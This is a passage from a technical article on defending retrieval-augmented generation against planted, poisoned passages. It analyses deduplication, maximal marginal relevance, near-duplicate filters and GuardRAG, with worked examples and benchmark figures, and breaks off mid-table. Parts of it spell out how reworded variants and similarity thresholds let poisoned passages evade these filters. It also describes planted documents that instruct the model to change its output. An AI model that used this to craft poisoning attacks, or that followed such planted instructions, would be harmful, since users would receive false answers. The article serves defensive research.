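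Removing most of the variants helps much more when the model processes each passage separately than when it processes them all together. Li and colleagues tested CPA-RAG against RobustRAG, a defense that gets an answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. With five retrieved passages, the attack succeeded 97% of the time when all five were poisoned and 13% when one was. With ten passages, the rate was 68% for five poisoned passages and 11% for one. However, a filter with the 0.8 threshold probably wouldn't reliably reduce five variants to one, because many of CPA-RAG's pairs fall below that threshold.

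### Mirrored pages and overlapping chunks

Exact matching still works against plain copies, including copies that the attacker didn't make. If several websites mirror a page that contains a false claim, the copies can fill several slots in the retrieved results. Hashing the text of each page removes the identical ones and takes almost no compute.

But mirrors often differ slightly. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on selecting training data, distinguishes exact copies from documents that match except for a header or footer. Hashing the whole page misses the second kind. Hashing each passage may miss them too, because a longer header shifts where the software splits the page. MinHash handles this case well as long as most of the text is the same.

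Fuzzy matching can also fail on long pages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) used SimHash, which gives similar texts similar hashes, and found that it wrongly matched long documents. For documents over 6,000 characters, the paper looked for long stretches of identical text instead.

Searching for identical stretches also catches overlapping chunks from the same page. Many RAG systems split documents into overlapping chunks so that no sentence loses its context at a boundary. With 200-word chunks that start every 50 words, a short poisoned sentence can appear in three or four chunks, and a single planted page can take several slots in the retrieved results. Comparing hashes misses this overlap because each chunk has a different hash. MinHash with the settings of Lee and colleagues would flag neighboring chunks only about 1% of the time, because their Jaccard similarity is about 0.59 over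 five-word sequences. But these chunks share 150 consecutive words, which a search for repeated runs of 50 tokens finds easily.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes two ways to handle such runs that would also work for retrieval: cutting the repeated text, or dropping a whole document when repeated text exceeds a set percentage of it. Dropping overlapping chunks frees slots for other pages. Cutting is safer when the repeated text is a standard legal notice or menu, because the rest of the passage may contain information that appears nowhere else.

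## Maximal marginal relevance against five planted copies

Duplicate removal makes a yes-or-no decision about each pair of passages, so its results depend heavily on the similarity threshold. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) instead penalizes passages for resembling those already selected. An attacker can offset some of this penalty with passages that match the question better than the legitimate ones do.

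### The 1998 rule

Carbonell and Goldstein designed maximal marginal relevance for people reading search results (*The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, 1998). *Summarization*, a longer paper by Goldstein and Carbonell from the same year, describes a reporter who searches for accounts of air disasters and gets thirty-odd results about the same crash. Every result is relevant, but most add nothing new.

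For each slot, MMR picks the passage d with the highest value of

λ × Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max Sim(d, d′)

Here q is the question, and the maximum runs over every passage d′ already picked. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the rule gives the ordinary relevance ranking, and lower values put more weight on how much a passage differs from those already picked.

The first slot has no penalty, so the most relevant passage always gets in. The penalty for later slots depends only on the most similar passage already picked, so it doesn't accumulate. If five variants are all equally alike, the fifth is penalized no more than the second.

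Goldstein and Carbonell show maximal marginal relevance separating two real duplicates. A search for Brazil's external debt in a collection of Reuters articles ranked two copies of one story eighth and ninth. With λ = 0.7, one copy rose to sixth and the other fell to 19th out of 20. The top article stayed first at every setting they show.

*The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries* suggests starting with a λ of about 0.3 to explore a subject, then moving to about 0.7 to focus on documents that may overlap or reinforce one another. LangChain and the sample code in Elastic's *Diversifying search results with Maximum Marginal Relevance* default to 0.5. Elastic recommends starting at 0.7, and using 0.7 to 0.9 when users know what they want, as they do with most factual questions to a RAG system. Those higher values protect less against an attacker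 because they penalize similar passages less.

### When a correct passage wins the next slot

Suppose MMR has already picked one poisoned passage. The best remaining poisoned passage has relevance r_p, and its highest similarity to anything picked is s_p. The best remaining correct passage has relevance r_c and similarity s_c. The correct passage wins the slot when

λr_c − (1 − λ)s_c > λr_p − (1 − λ)s_p

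which rearranges to

λ(r_p − r_c) < (1 − λ)(s_p − s_c)

Maximal marginal relevance weights relevance by λ and similarity to the passages already selected by 1 − λ. It therefore picks the correct passage over a poisoned one only when the poisoned passage's extra similarity exceeds λ/(1 − λ) times its lead in relevance. That multiplier is 0.43 at λ = 0.3, 1 at 0.5, 2.3 at 0.7 and 9 at 0.9. At λ = 0.9, a poisoned passage with a relevance lead of 0.10 would lose only if its similarity score were more than 0.90 higher than the correct passage's, which will almost never happen.

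### Five slots, worked through

In this example, MMR fills five slots from a pool of five poisoned passages, V1 to V5, and four correct ones, H1 to H4. Each correct passage has a similarity of 0.50 to every other passage, poisoned or correct. The table compares poisoned near-copies, whose similarity to one another is 0.95, with poisoned variants, whose similarity is 0.65. MMR picks V1 first in every case. After that, each remaining passage's score stays the same from slot to slot, because its highest similarity to the picked passages doesn't change.

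| Passage | Relevance | Near-copies, λ = 0.7 | Variants, λ = 0.7 | Variants, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.80 | Picked first | Picked first | Picked first |
| V2 | 0.79 | 0.268 | **0.358** | **0.070** |
| V3 | 0.78 | 0.261 | **0.351** | 0.065 |
| V4 | 0.77 | 0.254 | **0.344** | 0.060 |
| V5 | 0.76 | 0.247 | 0.337 | 0.055 |
| H1 | 0.70 | **0.340** | **0.340** | **0.100** |
| H2 | 0.68 | **0.326** | 0.326 | **0.090** |
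| H3 | 0.66 | **0.312** | 0.312 | **0.080** |
| H4 | 0.62 | **0.284** | 0.284 | 0.060 |
| Poisoned slots | | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Bold scores mark the four passages that fill the remaining slots. At λ = 0.7, MMR handles near-copies about as well as any rule that keeps one passage per group. If the attacker rewords the same claims until the similarity between passages drops to 0.65, the planted passages fill four slots. Lowering λ to 0.5 reduces that to two.

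The inequality also gives the similarity the attacker has to get below for each additional slot in this pool:

| Poisoned slots | Similarity must be below, λ = 0.7 | Similarity must be below, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 3 or more | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 4 or more | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The results also depend on how similar the correct passages are to one another. Suppose they agree closely, with a similarity of 0.80 instead of 0.50. With near-copies and λ = 0.7, H1 still takes the second slot, but H2's score then falls to 0.236, below those of V2, V3 and V4. The attacker gets four slots with almost identical passages, because MMR penalizes the correct passages for resembling one another and they have lower relevance scores than the planted ones.

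Rescaling can have a similar effect. Some systems stretch relevance scores so that the best passage in the pool gets 1 and the worst gets 0, but leave the similarities between passages unchanged. In the original pool, this widens the relevance gap between V2 and H1 from 0.09 to 0.50. The near-copies then fill all five slots at λ = 0.7, because even V5 scores 0.26, while H1 scores 0.16. A larger pool usually contains some much weaker passages, so the stretching is milder. An operator who copies a λ from another system should still check how that system scales its scores.

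### How different the variants can be

The attacker can't make the variants arbitrarily different, because they all have to stay close to the question. Let each of n poisoned passages have cosine similarity r to the question. With every vector scaled to length 1, each passage's vector splits into a part along the question's vector and a part at right angles to it:

vᵢ = r q + √(1 − r²) uᵢ

Here uᵢ has length 1 and is perpendicular to q. The cosine similarity of two passages is then

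vᵢ · vⱼ = r² + (1 − r²)(uᵢ · uⱼ)

The squared length of the sum of all the uᵢ can't be negative. That squared length equals n plus the sum of uᵢ · uⱼ over all ordered pairs of different passages, and there are n(n − 1) such pairs. The average of uᵢ · uⱼ is therefore at least −1/(n − 1), and so

mean pairwise cosine ≥ r² − (1 − r²)/(n − 1)

For n = 5 passages with relevance r = 0.78, the minimum average similarity between passages is about 0.51. This minimum rises quickly with relevance, from 0.36 at r = 0.7 to 0.76 at r = 0.9. An attacker who opens every passage with the exact question makes the passages more relevant but has less room to vary them.

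In the example, the minimum similarity of 0.51 is low enough for the attacker to take all five slots even at λ = 0.5, where the variants need a similarity below 0.56. To reach that minimum of 0.51, the attacker would have to make the perpendicular parts point away from one another in a balanced way, which takes the kind of planning found in *Divide and Doubt*.

The attacker may not need to go that far. Suppose no two passages in the pool, poisoned or correct, have anything in common beyond their closeness to the question, so that every uᵢ · uⱼ is zero. The similarity of two passages is then just the product of their relevances. If the top passage has relevance r₁, a passage with relevance r gets the score

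λr − (1 − λ)r r₁ = r[λ − (1 − λ)r₁]

For any λ of at least 0.5 and any r₁ below 1, the bracket is positive and the same for every passage. MMR then returns the ordinary relevance ranking, so the five most relevant passages keep their slots. The penalty changes the order only when some passages resemble one another more than their shared relevance to the question explains. Five texts that assert the same false answer will usually also share a name, a date or something similar, but the attacker can keep that shared part small.

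The minimum can't help a defender recognize poison, because its derivation uses only r and n. Five honest passages with a cosine of 0.78 to the question have the same minimum of 0.51. Their similarity to one another will often be well above it, because passages that answer the same question tend to describe the same people and events.

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared 588 planted documents with 1,478 human-written ones on the same contested topics. The median of each document's highest cosine similarity to any other document in its group was 0.798 for the planted documents and 0.772 for the human-written ones. The real difference may be somewhat bigger, because the larger human-written group gives each document more chances of a close match, but it would still be hard to find a similarity cutoff that separates the two groups.

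Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tried to separate poisoned from ordinary retrieval with a score that rises when a group of passages is large, close to the question and similar to each other. Across seven embedding models, a randomly chosen poisoned result scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one 66% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The similarity of the passages is therefore some evidence of poisoning, but far too little to identify it reliably.

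### The stress test on SciFact and NFCorpus

The November 2026 experiment by Sung and colleagues tested MMR on 623 queries, 300 from SciFact and 323 from NFCorpus, which holds 3,633 documents. For each query, they planted one, three or five documents and retrieved ten. Each planted document contains the full query followed by an instruction to the model, such as to reverse its text or reply in another language. The instructions come from four categories, so in any set of five at least two share a category. The planted documents are closely similar, though usually not exact copies.

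The main retriever matches words with BM25, a standard formula, and gets its embeddings from latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a document's word counts into a short vector, here 64 numbers long. MMR picks ten from the pool of 50 with λ = 0.7, using normalized relevance scores and measuring redundancy with these vectors.

Sung and colleagues measure ranking quality with nDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain). A relevant document at rank i contributes its relevance grade divided by log₂(i + 1). The score is the sum of these contributions over the top ten documents, divided by the highest sum that any ordering could give. If a query has one relevant document, the score is 1 when that document ranks first, 0.63 when it ranks second and 0.36 when it ranks sixth. Five planted documents at the top can therefore lower a perfect score to 0.36, and removing four of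 them would raise it to 0.63.

| Condition | SciFact exposure | SciFact nDCG@10 | NFCorpus exposure | NFCorpus nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted documents | 0 | 0.465 | 0 | 0.267 |
| One planted per query | 1.000 | 0.328 | 0.889 | 0.230 |
| Three planted | 1.000 | 0.232 | 0.907 | 0.186 |
| Five planted | 1.000 | 0.183 | 0.910 | 0.160 |
| Five planted, MMR | 1.000 | 0.234 | 0.910 | 0.164 |
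| Five planted, word-overlap filter | 0 | 0.440 | 0 | 0.138 |

MMR recovered 18% of the ranking quality that the attack destroyed on SciFact and 4% on NFCorpus. It added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical search.

The formula predicts the unchanged exposure, since a document that contains the whole query will often rank first. Exposure could fall only for queries where every planted document ranks below first place and MMR drops them all. It could rise if MMR promoted a planted document from further down the pool. The share of queries that returned a relevant document and no planted one also did not change, staying at zero on SciFact and 0.6% on NFCorpus.

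The study did not measure answers, or slot share under MMR, but the ranking scores give some indication of how many copies MMR removed. If MMR had cut five planted documents to one on SciFact, nDCG@10 should have been near 0.328, the score with one planted document. It was 0.234, almost exactly the score with three. MMR probably left several planted documents above the relevant ones, or also moved some relevant documents down.

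The second explanation seems more likely on NFCorpus. Without an attack, 62% of its queries have a relevant document in the top ten, but the top ten contain on average only 13% of a query's relevant documents. Many queries must therefore have a long list of relevant documents, and some of those will be similar enough that maximal marginal relevance penalizes them.

The experiment is a hard test for MMR because the attacker knows every word of the query. Sung and colleagues also tested attackers who knew less, but without MMR. On 162 longer SciFact queries, planted documents containing two randomly chosen query words reached the top ten for 40% of queries, and those containing four reached it for 90%. Such documents are less likely to rank first, so MMR might keep some of them out.

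In another experiment, the collection contained five planted documents for every query at once. On NFCorpus, an average of 6.2 of the top ten results were planted documents. That is more than the five written for each query because documents aimed at other queries were also retrieved. Those extra documents contain different queries, so MMR would probably penalize them less.

### A filter on shared words

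The word-overlap filter in the table scores each document by the share of the query's words it contains, with rare words counting for more. It doesn't compare documents with one another, so it can reject the top-ranked one. At a threshold of 0.95, it removed every document that contained the full query.

On SciFact, the filter lowered ranking quality only slightly, from 0.465 on the unfiltered, unpoisoned collection to 0.440 with or without the attack. MMR did much worse, at 0.234. On NFCorpus, the filter cut ranking quality on the unpoisoned collection from 0.267 to 0.134. Under attack, ranking quality with the filter was 0.138, worse than the 0.160 with no defense. NFCorpus queries average only 2.5 meaningful words, so a legitimate document about the subject will often contain all of them.

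Sung and colleagues point out that the filter is suited to this particular attack. When the planted documents contained only four of the query's words, exposure at the 0.95 threshold rose back to 78% on SciFact and 22% on NFCorpus. No setting worked well on both collections. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 reduced exposure to 5% and 0.3%, but ranking quality without an attack fell to 0.082 and 0.065.

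MMR looks better by comparison on NFCorpus, where it at least did no harm under attack. Of the two, only the filter can reduce exposure to zero, which it does by treating very close matches to the question as suspicious. A search system can't take that idea far, because it is supposed to find close matches.

### Slots and answers

Yang, Dong and colleagues measured both slot share and answers under MMR, for a different kind of attack. Their planted documents are accurate but argue only one side of a contested question, such as whether electronic voting machines are the best way to vote. They planted seven documents per topic on 42 topics, all in favor in one collection and all against in another. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 210 questions, using five documents for each. A second model rated every answer +1 if in favor, −1 if against and 0 if neutral. With no planted documents, the average was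 +0.043.

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) selected from a pool of 20 documents, with λ = 0.5. The researchers compared it with picking five documents from the pool at random, and with their own method, which uses a classifier to select two documents in favor, two against and one neutral.

| Selection | Planted among five, "for" collection | Planted among five, "against" collection | Average rating, "for" | Average rating, "against" |
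|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 1.74 | 1.42 | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Random five of 20 | 1.27 | 1.15 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| MMR | 1.05 | 0.90 | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Balanced by side | 1.18 | 0.99 | +0.153 | +0.038 |

MMR reduced the attacker's share of slots from 35% to 21% in one collection and from 28% to 18% in the other. Random selection achieved more than half of that reduction, so that part may have little to do with diversity. The planted documents were concentrated near the top of the pool, so any method that reached further down would have picked fewer of them.

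MMR looks more effective when judged by the answers. It roughly halved the shift in the average rating, while random selection reduced it much less. MMR probably helps more because it looks for dissimilar documents, which brings in some that support the other side. The confidence intervals for MMR and for no defense overlap slightly, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Balancing by side let through more planted documents than MMR did, but it brought the "against" collection close to neutral, while MMR left a clear tilt. Two documents can make different arguments for the same position, and MMR treats them as diverse. It has the same weakness with false answers, because variants that support one claim with different stories also look diverse.

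Li, Guo and Xu planted three passages per question that made the same false claim in different words, then gave the top five passages to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On Natural Questions, when at least one planted passage was retrieved, the attack succeeded 58% of the time without a defense and at least 54% of the time with maximal marginal relevance. The defense also lowered accuracy on unpoisoned questions by two percentage points.

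Another of their experiments helps explain why the gain was so small. They held the question and the honest evidence fixed and varied only the number of poisoned passages the model read. The model gave the attacker's answer 6% of the time with no poisoned passages, 48% with one, 54% with two and 58% with three. When a poisoned passage ranks first, MMR can't remove it. Even removing the other two would therefore have lowered the attack's success rate by only about ten points.

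## Near-duplicate filters against reworded passages

Maximal marginal relevance can select a passage similar to one already chosen if it is relevant enough, but a near-duplicate filter removes passages above its similarity threshold however relevant they are. An attacker who wants several poisoned passages in the results therefore has to keep their similarity to one another below that threshold. The July 2026 benchmark by Lee and Kim tests whether rewording the passages is enough to do this. Each question has six planted passages that support the same false answer, either as near-copies or in different words.

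### Building the groups

The questions come from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For each one, Lee and Kim chose a plausible false answer and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, write six passages of about 100 words supporting it. The model also rephrased the passages so that they shared fewer words, and Lee and Kim regenerated any group in which two passages were still too similar. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from a different family, then classified each passage as supporting the correct answer, the false one or both. Lee and Kim dropped a group if three or more of its passages supported only the correct answer.

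The released benchmark has 2,982 groups. Token Jaccard, which measures the overlap between two passages' words, averages 0.32 and never exceeds 0.60.

The check is fairly loose, since a group can pass even if two of its passages contradict the attacker. Lee and Kim read 100 of the released groups. In 92 of them, most passages promoted the false answer, and 76 met a stricter standard. Five models gave the attacker's answer about 3.6 percentage points more often on average in those 76 groups than in the full benchmark, so a more careful attacker would probably do slightly better than the published results.

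For 500 of the questions, Lee and Kim also built groups with no limit on shared words. The passages in these groups are almost identical, with a mean token Jaccard of about 1.00. These groups are an extreme case, because even PoisonedRAG's separately written passages differ more.

### What the filters catch

Lee and Kim ran the filters on the 500 questions that have both kinds of group. E5 is an open embedding model. Each honest pair is two unpoisoned passages on the same topic.

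| Filter | Threshold | Copied groups flagged | Reworded groups flagged | Honest pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Jaccard | 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| E5 cosine | 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| E5 cosine | 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| E5 cosine | 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Lee and Kim discarded groups with an overlap above 0.60 at an early step, so a token Jaccard filter that starts at 0.60 could catch almost none of the remaining groups, which largely explains its 0%. A threshold of 0.40 would probably catch some groups, but it would also flag some honest pairs, and Lee and Kim don't report results for it.

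Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, provide better evidence because they didn't select their rewrites for low overlap. They asked three language models to retell 200 news articles in their own words while keeping every fact, name and number. A filter that compared five-word sequences caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites. The median Jaccard similarity between a rewrite and its original was only 0.04 to 0.06. Even with the threshold lowered until the filter flagged 5% of a comparison set of other articles, it caught only 6% of one model's rewrites.

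Embeddings do much better. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 raises detection of reworded groups from 2.0% to 85.8%, while false positives rise from 0.2% to 1.8%. Catching most of the remaining 14.2% requires a threshold of 0.90, where 12.1% of honest pairs match. Lee and Kim describe their results pessimistically. They write that catching the remaining 14.2% makes false positives nine times as common, but that increase comes from lowering the threshold to 0.95, where the filter still misses those groups.

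Lowering the threshold to 0.95 raises detection by 84 percentage points and false positives by 1.6 points, while lowering it further to 0.90 raises detection by another 13 points and false positives by 10. On these figures, a threshold near 0.95 is a reasonable compromise. The results at these two thresholds don't support Li, Guo and Xu, who cite the benchmark as evidence that rewording defeats cosine filters.

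In their own test, a cosine filter lowered the attack success of their three reworded passages by at most four percentage points, about as little as MMR did. Accuracy on unpoisoned questions stayed at 32.8%. The filter probably removed very few passages of any kind, as a threshold as strict as E5's 0.99 would.

The 0.95 threshold used with E5 doesn't suit every embedding model. When Yang, Dong and colleagues used BGE-large on their one-sided documents, none of the planted ones had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with any other, so a filter with that threshold would have removed none of them. Six of the human-written documents did exceed it, including a pair of empty texts. The planted documents can argue for the same side in different ways, so they should be less alike than six passages that assert one false fact.

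A safer method is to set the threshold from similarities measured in the collection itself. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links each document to its ten nearest neighbors, samples half of those links, and sets the threshold 2.5 standard deviations above their mean similarity.

Metales and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each model so that it flagged 5% of the comparison articles. At these thresholds, five embedding models caught between 46% and 75% of the rewrites. These rates are lower than E5's 85.8%, but they are for matching one rewrite to its original, whereas a group of six gives the filter 15 pairs to match.

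A simpler test caught 91%. It measures how many of the later article's names, dates and numbers also appear in the earlier one, and it worked well because the rewriting models had to keep those details. When Metales and colleagues told one model to add invented names, figures and quotes, the test caught 78%. Poisoned passages that a model writes separately may share even fewer details, so the test could do worse on them.

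### From pairs to lists

Lee and Kim's table gives detection rates for groups but false-positive rates for pairs, which makes the filters look more precise than they are. A retrieved list of ten passages contains 45 pairs, and a false match can occur in any of them. If each honest pair matches with probability p, and matches are independent, the chance of at least one match among m pairs is

1 − (1 − p)^m

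The table below applies this to lists of six honest passages, which have 15 pairs like the planted groups, and to lists of ten.

| E5 threshold | Reworded groups flagged | Six honest passages, at least one match | Ten honest passages, at least one match | Ten honest passages, average matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 86% | 99.7% | 5.4 |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 24% | 56% | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 3% | 9% | 0.1 |

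Lee and Kim don't say how many matching pairs it takes to flag a group. If one is enough, the fair comparison is with a group of six honest passages. A threshold of 0.95 still separates the two fairly well, flagging 86% of poisoned groups and 24% of honest ones. At 0.90 the filter flags nearly everything, and at 0.99 it flags honest groups slightly more often than poisoned ones.

A false match in 56% of lists matters less for a filter that collapses duplicates than for a defense that treats any match as a sign of an attack. The filter drops a passage only if it matches one already kept, so it can't drop more passages than there are matching pairs. At 0.95, it drops at most 0.8 passages out of ten on average. This figure is 45 × p, whether or not the pairs match independently. Each dropped passage also has a close match still in the list, which may preserve much of its content.

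Assuming independence gives only a rough estimate because matches tend to occur together. If passage A closely resembles B, and B closely resembles C, then A and C are probably similar too. Some lists will therefore contain many matches and most will contain none, which lowers the chance of at least one match. With p = 1.8%, that chance could range from 1.8%, if all 45 pairs always matched together, to 81%, if no list ever had more than one match.

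Metales and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of a filter based on names, numbers and quotations. They had a model rewrite each of 20 articles ten times, and the filter missed 6% of the rewrites. If the misses had been independent, at least one rewrite would have got through for 46% of the articles. The actual figure was 15%, because the misses were concentrated in a few articles.

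The pair rates may also be too low for real searches, because ten passages that a retriever picks for one question are probably more alike than two passages that only share a topic. Lee and Kim don't describe how they chose their honest pairs, so the size of this effect is unclear.

A filter can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one match. CleanBase flags documents only when at least three are all similar to one another. Ten passages form 120 possible triples, so if each pair matched independently with probability p = 1.8%, fewer than one honest list in a thousand would contain a matching triple. In practice, honest documents form matching triples more often. Jin and colleagues, using their own threshold, wrongly flagged up to 4% of the honest documents across six collections. The rate for Natural Questions was 1.8%, or about 48,000 documents.

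### How copies and rewording affect answers

Lee and Kim also tested how a model responds to copied and reworded groups. They skipped retrieval and gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages per question: six poisoned, two that supported the correct answer and two fillers. The model answered the same 500 questions with each kind of group.

| Output | Six copies | Six reworded passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
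| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Another wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The model gave the attacker's answer nearly six times as often with reworded passages as with copies, but it was also correct slightly more often with reworded passages. With copies, it mostly gave other wrong answers or no answer.

With ordinary retrieval and no planted passages, the same model answered 44% to 47% of the full benchmark correctly, depending on the retriever. This suggests that the copies lowered accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points, although the full benchmark isn't an exact baseline for the 500 questions. Removing the copies might restore many of those correct answers, but it could lower the attack success rate by at most four points. Measuring only attack success would therefore miss most of the benefit.

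Six identical passages produced a surprising number of other wrong answers, and the strict exact-match scoring may explain some of them. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Lee and Kim had to correct the recorded false answer for about a third of the groups because the passages mostly promoted a different one. If any such mismatches remained in the copied groups, successful attacks would count as other wrong answers.

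Models may also discount text that repeats word for word. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people, each reported by one or more invented news outlets, and asked whether the claim was true. No report contradicted the claim. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings |
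|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, which fits the weak effect of six copies in Lee and Kim's test. But Llama 3.2 accepted claims about twice as often with copies as with different wordings, the opposite of what Lee and Kim found. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly accepted more claims with different wordings. The small difference for phi4 could be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything. So whether rewording makes an attack more persuasive depends on the model, and Lee and Kim compared copied and reworded groups on only one model.

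The reworded groups were tested much more widely than the copied ones. On the full benchmark, with the same mix of passages, five models gave the attacker's answer 16% to 22% of the time. With ordinary retrieval, which put about four of the six planted passages in the top ten, the range was 15% to 22%. Reworded passages are clearly a threat to all five models, but the sixfold gap between rewording and copying was measured on only one model, with one fixed mix of passages. The gap could be quite different with more correct passages in the list or fewer poisoned ones.

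An attacker may only need to reword one argument rather than come up with several. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models up to ten web documents that opposed their initial answer to a yes-or-no question. Rewrites of a single document changed the answer for 70% to 77% of questions, compared with 63% to 68% for documents from different sources. For Llama 3.1 70B, documents from different sources were more effective when there were one or two, but rewrites became more effective as the number of documents grew.

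Rewrites had less effect on that model when the context already contained one document for each side. This is another reason to refill freed slots with passages that may contradict the attacker's claim.

### What remains after collapsing

Lee and Kim counted how many groups each filter flagged but didn't collapse the groups and ask the questions again, so their detection rates don't show how many poisoned passages would remain. Collapsing a group of six passages leaves one if all 15 pairs match, but five if only one pair matches.

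The difference could be large at the 0.95 threshold. If one matching pair is enough to flag a group and matches are independent, a detection rate of 85.8% requires a match in only about 12% of pairs, because 1 − (1 − 0.12)^15 is about 0.86. Collapsing would then leave an average of 4.6 of the six passages. In practice, matches tend to occur together, so some groups would shrink much further and others hardly at all. The filter might therefore remove far fewer passages than you would expect from the 85.8% detection rate, even though it would reliably reduce the near-identical copies to one.

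Collapsing passages can also weaken legitimate evidence. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured how strongly a set of passages pushed four small models toward one of two answers. Merging four separate pieces of evidence into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 percentage points, even though every word remained. A filter that mistakes independent passages for duplicates does more harm because it also deletes words. In a related test, cutting a 160-word extract to 40 words reduced its influence by another 3 to 30 points.

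An attacker benefits when a filter treats variants of a passage as separate evidence. Splitting the same 160 words across four records increased their influence by 10 to 33 points.

Li, Guo and Xu used reworded passages to test a defense similar to collapsing. One version of the defense finds the cluster with the highest suspicion score and keeps only its most central passage. This reduced attack success from 58% to 49%, close to the 48% they had measured when the model read one poisoned passage. Accuracy on unpoisoned questions fell from 33% to 28%. Discarding the whole cluster reduced attack success to 17% and accuracy to 19%.

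## GuardRAG, which removes near-duplicates and then a suspicious cluster

GuardRAG, a defense from October 2026, keeps one passage from each group of near-duplicates, then deletes one whole cluster of passages that are similar but not nearly identical. Keeping one passage from a suspicious cluster can leave the attacker a place in the retrieved results, while deleting the cluster can remove the evidence for the correct answer.

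### From ten passages to a filtered list

GuardRAG works between retrieval and the answer, and it needs no extra calls to a language model. *GuardRAG* describes three stages.

In the first stage, GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five and drops any whose cosine similarity to a higher-ranked passage is at least 0.98. PoisonedRAG's black-box passages for HotpotQA have an average similarity of about 0.94 in the embedding model GuardRAG uses, so this stage removes copies but lets most reworded variants through.

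The second stage groups the remaining passages by distance. For vectors of length 1, the distance between two passages is

d = √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity)

Vectors that point in the same direction have a distance of 0, and vectors with a cosine of 0.98 have a distance of 0.2. The software finds each passage's distance to its nearest neighbor and sorts these distances. It then sets a threshold, τ, at the midpoint of the largest gap between consecutive values. Poisoned passages tend to have close neighbors and other passages usually don't, so this gap should separate the two groups.

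Clustering starts with each passage in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the average over all pairs of passages, one from each group, and merging stops once every pair of groups is more than τ apart. If the calculated τ exceeds 0.702, the software sets it to zero, so no clusters form and the third stage removes nothing. The researchers set this cap at 80% of the average distance between two retrieved passages in 300 searches of unpoisoned collections, which was 0.877.

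The third stage scores every cluster that has at least three passages:

score = r × log(n + 1) / σ

Here r is the cosine similarity between the question and the cluster's center, n is the number of passages in the cluster, and σ is their average distance from the center. The software deletes the cluster with the highest score. It sets no minimum score, so if an unpoisoned pool contains a single cluster of three passages, GuardRAG deletes it.

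A cluster's tightness affects its score more than its size does. If all the passages in a cluster are equally far apart, growing from three passages to five raises the score by 18%, while halving the distances doubles it. Size can still determine which cluster scores higher when the scores would otherwise be close. For example, four correct paraphrases score 9% higher than three poisoned passages that are equally tight and equally relevant, so GuardRAG would delete the correct passages and keep the poisoned ones.

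### A search that works and one that goes wrong

One HotpotQA question asks what a football statistics body voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. Five of the ten retrieved passages gave the false answer "World's Best Defender". One gave the correct answer, World's Best Goalkeeper, another identified the father, and three were irrelevant. The distance to the nearest neighbor was 0.32 to 0.36 for the false passages and 0.61 to 0.95 for the others. The threshold was 0.486, between the two ranges, so GuardRAG deleted exactly the five false passages, and the model answered correctly.

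The second search asked which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. Of the ten passages retrieved, five poisoned ones named Montgomery County, four honest ones correctly named Lehigh County, and one was an apartment listing. This time the honest passages also had close neighbors. The largest gap separated the apartment listing from everything else, which put the threshold at 0.697. The other nine passages formed one cluster, and GuardRAG deleted all of them. The model still answered Lehigh County, presumably from its training, since the apartment listing was the only passage left.

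That threshold was just below the cap of 0.702. If the irrelevant apartment listing had been 0.84 from its nearest neighbor instead of 0.82, the threshold would have exceeded the cap, and GuardRAG would have deleted no passages instead of nine, leaving all five false ones in place.

Choosing the threshold separately for each question still works better than fixing it in advance. With a fixed threshold of 0.6, the method removed 83% to 89% of poisoned passages and 8% to 24% of honest ones, depending on the collection. The adaptive threshold removed 95% to 100% of poisoned passages and 3% to 10% of honest ones.

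### Deleting a cluster or keeping one passage from it

The table below compares collapsing and deletion on invented pools of ten passages. Collapsing applies to every cluster, while deletion, as in GuardRAG's third stage, removes only the top-scoring cluster of three or more passages.

| Pool | After collapsing | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 false in one cluster; 2 correct and 3 irrelevant outside it | 1 false, 2 correct, 3 irrelevant | 2 correct, 3 irrelevant |
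| 2 false in one cluster, 4 correct in another; 4 irrelevant | 1 false, 1 correct, 4 irrelevant | 2 false, 4 irrelevant |
| 5 false and 4 correct in the same cluster, a false one ranked first; 1 irrelevant | 1 false, 1 irrelevant | 1 irrelevant |

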